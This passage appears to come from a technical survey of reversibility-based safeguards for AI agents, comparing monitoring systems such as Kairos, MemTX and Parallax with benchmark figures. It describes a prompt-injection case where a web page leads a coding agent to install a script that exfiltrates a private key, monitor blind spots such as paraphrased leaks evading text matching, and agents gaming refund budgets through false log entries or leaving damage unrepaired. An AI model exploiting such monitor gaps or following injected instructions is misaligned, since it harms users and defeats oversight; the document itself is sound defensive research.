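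Shaik and Venkataraman tested agents that learn without outside resets. When a simulated robot arm moved objects on a table, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the targets moved closer to the edge. No runs ended this way when a shelf caught the objects within the arm's reach. In a separate navigation task, agents using Sorstkins and colleagues' method were also trapped more often as the inescapable area grew.

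### Counting irreversible actions

Once a designer has decided which actions are irreversible, the simplest impact measure is the number of them the agent takes. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024), an MIT master's thesis, studies how often a robot takes irreversible actions while helping a person whose goal changes. The robot's world has two or four locations, and an irreversible action removes a route.

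When the person acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often, although changing goals were studied partly because they might make a robot more reluctant to remove routes. When the person acted optimally, the robot rarely took any irreversible actions. These worlds are too small to be a basis for predicting what an office agent would do, but the results show that uncertainty about the future doesn't automatically make an agent cautious.

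A monitor could take this count from the action record and cap it. The cap would be a budget in which each irreversible action counts as 1 and every other action counts as 0. Deleting a worthless file with no backup would then count as much as deleting the only copy of a contract.

### Holding, blocking and copying

Three systems from 2026 apply reversibility to language-model agents at different moments. Kairos delays an effect, MemTX blocks an irreversible call until the information it relies on passes certain checks, and Parallax makes a copy before a destructive action.

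#### Kairos

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent in a virtual machine and places a monitor at its boundary. Under a policy, the monitor releases effects it can trace to trusted sources, refuses any that an explicit rule forbids, and holds uncertain ones where it can while the agent carries on. To hold them, it applies file changes to a temporary copy and answers some outgoing requests with a stand-in reply. Before a held effect becomes irreversible, a person or another language model decides whether to release it. *KAIROS* implements the delaying monitors that Ligatti and colleagues described in theory.

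The delay gives the monitor more evidence. In one example, a coding agent follows instructions on a web page to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Installing such scripts is often legitimate, so the monitor holds the change. When the agent later saves its work, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the monitor discards the script.

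Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, on a benchmark of open-ended tasks called AgentDyn, and on AutoDojo, where the attacker rewrites its instructions to get past the defence.

| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
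| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

A stricter version that refused every uncertain effect completed only 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded at about the same rate. That version removed both the delay and the second model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the delay contributed. The benchmarks used simulated tools instead of the virtual machine. In separate speed tests, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request.

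Kairos can't undo an effect after releasing it. It also can't hold a request when the agent needs the real response, such as fetching a web page, so it has to decide on those requests immediately. When it discards a held effect, the agent's context still contains the stand-in reply, so the monitor has to notify the agent that the action never happened. On AgentDyn under attack, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, compared with 62% for tasks that continued past two or more.

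#### MemTX

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that share a memory. One agent may note that an order qualifies for a refund, and another may pay the refund before anyone finds that the note was wrong. MemTX marks each new note as tentative and commits it only after checking that evidence supports it, that it is still valid, and that it doesn't conflict with other notes. Until then, MemTX blocks irreversible tool calls. If a committed note later proves false, MemTX follows recorded links to everything derived from the note, withdraws those beliefs, and marks summaries for rebuilding.

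On 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that caused no harm with any of five language models. With four of the models, it also completed the most tasks on a separate set of 90 cases. With GPT-5.5 it completed 75.6%, against 77.8% for the best alternative, a statistical tie. Li and colleagues wrote the cases to test for the failures that MemTX addresses, so these figures don't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

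If the agent has already paid a refund, MemTX only records it as a "leaked" effect. For reversible actions, it logs that someone should compensate but doesn't do so itself. It also gives each tool a fixed reversibility label, which doesn't fit a refund that staff can cancel for an hour before it settles, because the refund starts out reversible and becomes irreversible.

#### Parallax

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that checks each action and then takes a snapshot before overwriting or deleting a file or changing a configuration. A user can restore the snapshot with a command. By default the system keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, so enough later changes could displace a snapshot that a user still needs.

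The system blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks in its default configuration and none of 50 legitimate actions. A stricter setting blocked every attack but also 36% of the legitimate actions. These figures measure the checks made before an action, and Fokou reports no test of how often restoration works.

Snapshots can't reverse sent emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and Fokou recommends human approval for those. Programs that the agent writes are another likely gap, because the checks examine the command that starts a program but not its contents. The system may therefore not identify which files to copy before the program runs.

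### What the record contributes to undoing

A record of actions helps with reversal because it shows what to undo and in what order. But an entry such as "deleted draft.txt" doesn't contain the draft, so restoring the file also requires a copy from before the deletion. Reversing an action's later effects requires links between those effects and the action. For example, MemTX can find a summary based on a false note only if the agent recorded where the summary came from.

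An append-only record never returns to an earlier state. After the firm restores the draft, the folder looks as if nothing had happened, but the record contains both the deletion and the restoration. Planning under a history-based rule requires including the record in the agent's state. The agent can then never return to an earlier state, so every action is irreversible by Grinsztajn and colleagues' definition. A precedence network that took the record as input would also order any two moments correctly just by comparing the record's length at each. Estimates of reversibility should therefore exclude the record.

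For the same reason, a rule has to specify what a restoration changes. For example, the office agent should keep its label even if it deletes its notes on the deal file. It is less obvious whether restoring a file should also restore some of the agent's budget.

### Refunds for reversed deletions

Suppose the office agent has a budget of 10, uses 5 by deleting the wrong file, and then restores the file from a backup. Without a refund, it can make only one more deletion, although nothing is missing. It also gains nothing from the repair, so if restoring files takes time, an agent that maximises reward does better by leaving the file deleted. The budget can even prevent a repair if the agent has too little left to email a correction.

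A full refund keeps the agent useful but lets it take the same risk repeatedly. Suppose each restoration independently has a 1% chance of failing, and the agent receives a refund only when the restoration succeeds.

| Refund after a successful restoration | Deletions possible if every restoration succeeds | Chance of losing at least one file permanently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.0% |
| 4 units | 6 | 5.9% |
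| 5 units | Unlimited | 63% within 100 deletions |

Even with full refunds, the agent can permanently lose at most two files, because a failed restoration isn't refunded. The budget now limits unrepaired deletions rather than all deletions. But if the agent keeps deleting and restoring files, it will almost certainly reach that limit. Full refunds also don't limit temporary harm, such as the time when clients can't find their files.

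The partial refund assigns 4 units to the loss of the file and 1 to the risk that it can't be restored. This seems the best of the three options for an agent that makes occasional mistakes, provided the firm can estimate how often restoration fails. The agent regains units by correcting an error, but repeated errors still use up its budget.

Refunding budget for a reversed action is an enabling rule, so a false log entry can give the agent more permissions. If the agent restores a file, the monitor should check that the file's hash matches the original's before refunding the budget. For a mistaken payment, it should wait until the money comes back, since a logged request for repayment doesn't mean anyone has paid. It should refund nothing for an email that leaked a deal. Someone also has to confirm that the original action was a mistake and not useful work.

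### Where each approach fails alone

A reversibility requirement can fail to flag a dangerous sequence until its last step. Suppose the office agent reads the deal file, reads a list of investors and writes a summary in a private folder. The reads change no files, and the agent can delete the summary, so all three actions pass. The agent then emails the summary to an investor. This email is irreversible, but so is a harmless email to the caterer. A rule based only on reversibility has to block both or allow both, whereas the email ban can block the leak because the agent has already read the deal file.

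A history-based rule can fail at the first step. An agent that has just started has an empty record, and under a tightening rule it has the most permissions at that point. If its first action is to delete the only copy of a contract, the email ban doesn't apply and the deletion fits within the budget. A reversibility check would stop the deletion if the monitor had information showing that no other copy existed.

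Kairos combines the two approaches by tracking the sensitive text that the agent has read and checking outgoing messages for it before they become irreversible. It recognises that text by matching words and values, so a message that gave the deal's price in another form could pass the check. The email ban would still block that message, along with the harmless one to the caterer.
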